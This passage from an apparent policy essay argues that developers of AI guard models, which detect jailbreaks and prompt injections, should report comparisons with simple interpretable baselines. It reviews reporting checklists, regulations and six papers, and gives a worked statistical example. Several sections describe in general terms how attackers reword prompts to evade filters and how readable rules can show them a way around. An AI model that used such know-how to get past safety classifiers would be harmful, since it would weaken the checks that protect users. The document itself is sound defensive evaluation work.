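He et al. instead explain an existing reward model. Their system reads two answers and lists possible reasons why one scored higher, such as "gives a concrete example". Another language model then adds a concrete example to the lower-scoring answer and removes the one in the higher-scoring answer. If the reason is right, adding the example should raise the score and removing it should lower the score.

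For the reward model on which the system did best, 48% of its reasons passed both tests, compared with 36% of those written by GPT-4o. Some reasons that passed may still be wrong, because the tests can confuse content with length. Adding an example usually makes an answer longer, and removing one makes it shorter, so a reward model that rewarded only length would seem to value examples. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show whether the example itself made the difference.

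## What reporting rules ask for and what safety papers report

Anyone with the labels for a test can run a token count or a word-frequency classifier on it in minutes. Developers can usually choose whether to publish the result, but Rudin's weaker rule would require them to. Five existing sets of rules and recommendations cover machine learning in science, medicine, biology, banking and EU law. Only the one for biology lists a comparison with simple models as a requirement.

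### Checklists for researchers

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist of 32 items for research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Item 5f is a "justification that model comparisons are against appropriate baselines". The guidance adds that researchers should describe how they trained and tuned the baselines, since a new method can look good merely because they tuned the baselines less. But an appropriate baseline needn't be simpler than the new model, so another neural network would satisfy the item.

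Kapoor and colleagues let authors and referees decide which checklist items are relevant to a study. They exclude research that aims to improve machine-learning methods, which describes most papers about guard models, though they think parts of the checklist could be useful there. They also exclude companies' own prediction systems, partly because a company can often check whether its predictions came true. That reason fits advertising, where a company finds out whether a user clicked, better than safety, where it may never learn that its classifier missed an attack.

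*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models. None of its 27 main items requires a comparison with a simpler model. Authors must explain why they developed the model, "including references to existing models", and justify the type of model. They must also list the measures they used to evaluate it and, "if relevant, to compare multiple models". A hospital could follow every item and publish a neural network that predicts heart attacks without checking whether a five-item point score does as well. The checklist doesn't require that check because Collins and colleagues intended it to cover how researchers report their work, not how they develop or evaluate a model.

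Biologists went further in *DOME* (Walsh, Fishman and colleagues, 2020), a set of recommendations written with experts from ELIXIR, a European network for biological data. *DOME* marks each item as a requirement or a recommendation. "Compare with public methods & simple models (baselines)" is a requirement, as are confidence intervals and statistical tests, which researchers need to claim that a method beats its baselines. Authors must also state whether their model is a black box or interpretable, though *DOME* doesn't recommend one over the other.

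A linear probe would meet this requirement because it is a simple model, even though nobody can read it. The requirement is also binding only where a journal or referee enforces it.

### Rules for banks and for companies in the EU

American bank regulators issued guidance on the risks of models in 2011 and replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "a comparison of alternative assumptions and methodologies" among the tests that a bank may run. It also suggests "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" as ways to check a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. Both suggestions are optional, and the models used for benchmarking don't have to be simpler than the one being checked.

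The guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new. It therefore covers a bank's fraud model but not its chatbot, and it might not cover a guard model built from a language model. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to request information about generative and agentic AI, so the exclusion may change.

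The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. The required contents, listed on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, include the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made". They also include the test procedures, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and an explanation of why those metrics are appropriate. The list does not include a comparison with a simpler model, though a company might add one when it explains its design choices.

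The National Law Review also reports that an amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. A chatbot's safety classifier doesn't obviously belong to any of these areas. The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) separately requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to provide "a detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results", but it doesn't mention baselines either.

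### Which baselines do six papers report?

Six papers from June 2025 to August 2026 show some of what researchers report when no rule requires them to. Four are about guard models, and two are by AI companies about their own classifiers. The sample is far too small to represent the field, and it excludes papers like Majhi and colleagues', whose purpose was to compare readable and neural classifiers.

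This section introduces three of the six papers. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025) describes five classifiers that the security company Javelin developed to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether filters stop well-known jailbreaks. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 guard models on prompts, final answers and the reasoning that models write before answering.

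| Paper | Models in the main comparison | Closest to an interpretable baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Datta and Rajasekar | Five classifiers built on language models, open guard models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 mini | Random forest on a network's features |
| Xin and colleagues | Guard models, OpenAI's moderation service, a detector based on gradients, general language models | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues (Anthropic) | Linear probe, fine-tuned language models, the previous system | Linear probe |
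| Kramár and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | Several kinds of probe, three Gemini models | Linear probe |
| Islam and Surdeanu | The same network without word labels, guard models, OpenAI's moderation service | None |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 guard models | None |

None of these comparisons includes a keyword rule, a word-frequency classifier or any other model a person can read. Datta and Rajasekar rate the interpretability of their random forest as "moderate" because developers can see which inputs affect its output most. But those inputs come from a language model and are as unreadable as a probe's. If a reporting rule didn't define "interpretable", a company could submit a model like this as its interpretable baseline.

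Islam and Surdeanu did include a useful baseline for testing whether labels for individual words help, by training the same network with and without them. When the small model was trained on AEGIS2.0 and tested on ToxicChat, the labels raised its F1 from 57.1 to 67.6. This comparison doesn't show whether the task needs a neural network at all. Adding a word-frequency classifier to test that would have taken little extra work, since the researchers had already counted how often each word occurred in safe and unsafe contexts to adjust their training.

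Even a baseline that gives every prompt the same answer would have helped readers of two of the papers. Four of Datta and Rajasekar's nine test sets contain only harmless prompts, so flagging nothing gets a perfect score on them. A fifth contains only harmful prompts, so flagging everything gets a perfect score. On ToxicChat, where 2% of the prompts are harmful, flagging nothing is 98% accurate. Test sets with one label are still useful for measuring false alarms or misses, provided the threshold stays the same on all of them.

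Wu and colleagues rank guard models by F1. About 57% of their prompts are unsafe, so flagging every prompt would score 73 on their 100-point scale. Six of the 18 guard models scored lower than this on prompts. A low-scoring model can still be more practical than flagging everything if it rarely raises false alarms, even if it misses many attacks. But a reader who sees a score of 70 might think the model does fairly well, and adding a row to the table for flagging every prompt would correct that impression.

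Wu and colleagues also took their unsafe prompts from one collection and their safe prompts from another, a collection of real conversations. Three language models then relabeled all the prompts. A word-frequency classifier trained on part of the data would show how easily the two collections can be told apart. Xin and colleagues guarded against this problem by pairing each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic.

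### How to compare two classifiers on the same attacks

Suppose that a company does run the comparison. It tests its guard model and a word-frequency classifier on the same 2,000 attacks, with these invented results:

| | Baseline catches | Baseline misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model catches | 1,830 | 70 | 1,900 |
| Guard model misses | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 1,860 | 140 | 2,000 |

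The guard model detects 95% of the attacks and the baseline 93%. Whether the guard model is really better depends on the 100 attacks that only one of them caught. It won 70 of these and lost 30, so its lead is (70 − 30) / 2,000, or 2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for such a difference is

2 points ± 1.96 × √(70 + 30 − (70 − 30)² / 2,000) / 2,000

which works out at 2 ± 1, or about 1 to 3 points. If the classifiers were equally good, each of the 100 disagreements would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 70 to 30 would happen less than once in 10,000 tests.

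A reader who knew only the two totals couldn't do this calculation. Treating the totals as results from two separate groups of attacks gives a wider interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. The interval also depends on the overlap. With the same totals, if the guard model alone had caught 120 attacks and the baseline alone 80, the lead would still be 2 points, but the interval would be 0.6 to 3.4. Companies should publish how many attacks both classifiers caught, along with the two detection rates.

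The formula assumes that the attacks are independent, but those in jailbreak datasets often aren't. Suppose someone made the 2,000 attacks by inserting 50 questions into each of 40 templates. If a classifier's result depended only on the template, the test would effectively contain 40 independent attacks, and the interval would run from roughly −5 to +9 points. The interval also doesn't cover kinds of attack missing from the test, which is why researchers also hold out whole datasets, as Fomin did.

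None of these numbers mean much unless both classifiers wrongly flag the same share of harmless prompts. The company should match the false alarms before it counts any attacks:

1. Choose a false positive rate, such as 1%.
2. Set each classifier's threshold so that it flags 1% of a separate collection of harmless prompts.
3. Keep those thresholds and run both classifiers on the attacks and on new harmless prompts.

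Suppose the company had skipped this, and its guard model flagged 2% of harmless prompts while the baseline flagged 1%. Lowering the baseline's threshold until it also flagged 2% might catch another 40 attacks, which would erase the guard model's lead. The difference in false alarms also matters when harmless prompts far outnumber attacks. In a million prompts with 1,000 attacks, a guard model with a 2-point lead in detection and one extra point of false positives would catch 20 more attacks than the baseline but block almost 10,000 more harmless prompts.

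Comparing detectors at the same false-alarm rate takes far more harmless prompts than the few hundred in Akinrele and Gowda's test. With 10,000 harmless prompts, a 1% limit allows 100 false alarms, and a detector that produces 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8% to 1.2% for its true rate.

The company might also look at the 30 attacks that only the baseline caught. Blocking a prompt when either classifier flags it would catch 1,930 attacks, but could raise the false positive rate to as much as 2%. A fair test would then compare the combination with the guard model alone at the same false positive rate.

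### Why require it?

The main argument for requiring a comparison with a simple baseline is that the people who could run it have little reason to publish it. A company that sells a guard model gains nothing from showing that a word-frequency classifier scores within 2 points of its product. Its customers would like to know, but they usually lack the training data to check. Even a low baseline score would be useful to them, because they would learn that the test was hard for a simple model.

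There is some evidence that checklists change what researchers do. Kapoor and colleagues describe a checklist that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced in 2019. The share of submitted papers that included code and data rose from about half the year before to more than 75% afterwards, although the checklist only recommended including them. Other factors may have contributed to the rise.

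Promises to share data on request work much less well. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers that included such a promise, and in 93% of cases the authors never provided the data. A rule that let companies provide baseline scores on request would probably have the same problem, so the scores should be in the published report.

### Cost and weak baselines

Computing costs are hardly an obstacle for text, as Majhi and colleagues' estimates showed, and a developer who has trained a guard model already has the labeled prompts. Most of the expense is paying someone who can tune the baseline properly, and it grows when the data aren't ordinary text. For recordings of an agent's actions, someone has to invent the features first, and for images there may be no readable baseline worth the effort. In that case, a rule could accept a baseline that always gives the same answer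 and one that uses a length cut-off, with an explanation of why there is nothing better.

Deliberately weak baselines are a more serious problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rightly argue in *SelfGrader* that keyword lists cannot cover every harmful request and also flag harmless ones. A company could therefore make its own detector look good by comparing it with a keyword list. In Shire and Kim's tests, a fixed list did far worse than a word-count classifier, yet both would count as interpretable baselines under a vague rule.

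A more specific rule could prevent the worst cases by naming the type of baseline, requiring the same training data and a similar amount of tuning for both models, and making companies publish their settings. An outsider who suspected a weak baseline could then try to build a better one, at least when the data are public. When they aren't, somebody independent needs access. The bank guidance describes a useful practice called "effective challenge", in which experts who didn't build a model examine it critically and have enough standing in the organization to get it changed. None of this guarantees a good baseline, but even a mediocre word-frequency classifier is more informative than no baseline.

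### Attackers who adapt

Public tests use attacks that somebody has already written, whereas a real attacker who gets blocked will try something else. This is a problem for the black box's score too, so it doesn't justify leaving out only the baseline. But it may be worse for a word-frequency classifier, which is easier to fool by rewording, so a tie on old attacks can make the baseline look better than it is.

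The fairest remedy is to have the same testers attack both classifiers, but few companies would pay for testing on Anthropic's scale for a model they don't plan to use. Testing the baseline on the attacks written for the guard model would take little effort, but it would favor the baseline, because the testers were trying to fool the guard model. A cheaper compromise than full testing is to reword a sample of the attacks and report both classifiers' scores on the new versions.

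Evading a filter can also weaken an attack. Xin and colleagues found that some advanced jailbreaks got past the filters but were less successful overall. So a baseline that attackers can evade may still make their work harder, though how much depends on the attack. The objection can only be partly answered, and a company that reports a baseline on old attacks should state that nobody tried to evade it.

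### Rules that attackers can read

Wang and colleagues note that making a guardrail more interpretable may give attackers new ways around it. That is a reason to keep a deployed classifier's weights secret, but a duty to report accuracy, such as the one Rudin proposes, doesn't require publishing the weights.

Publishing a baseline's settings and training data, the remedy for weak baselines, conflicts somewhat with secrecy, because anyone could then rebuild the baseline and read its weights. If the company uses only the guard model, those weights don't describe the classifier an attacker has to get past. They might still contain hints about it, since both models learned from the same prompts and may have picked up the same telltale words. A company with secret training data could give the details to an auditor and publish only the scores.

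### A duty to report is not a duty to deploy

Many objections to a reporting rule actually apply to Rudin's ban, which would stop a company from deploying a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A regulator who enforced the ban would have to decide what counts as equal. In the invented example, the guard model's 2-point lead is unlikely to be chance, but it may still be too small to matter. It probably wouldn't matter to a forum that wants to find posts about cheating in a video game, but for a classifier that blocks instructions for biological weapons, even a lead of 0.2 points might be too much to give up.

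A duty to deploy would also depend heavily on the choice of test. Majhi and colleagues' readable classifier nearly tied with Gemma on familiar sources but detected far fewer attacks from new ones, though it also raised fewer false alarms. A regulator who had seen only the results on familiar sources might have forced a company to replace Gemma with a classifier that misses most attacks from new sources. Under a duty to report, the company could have kept Gemma and added the readable classifier's results to a table, and a customer who saw them could have asked for a harder test.
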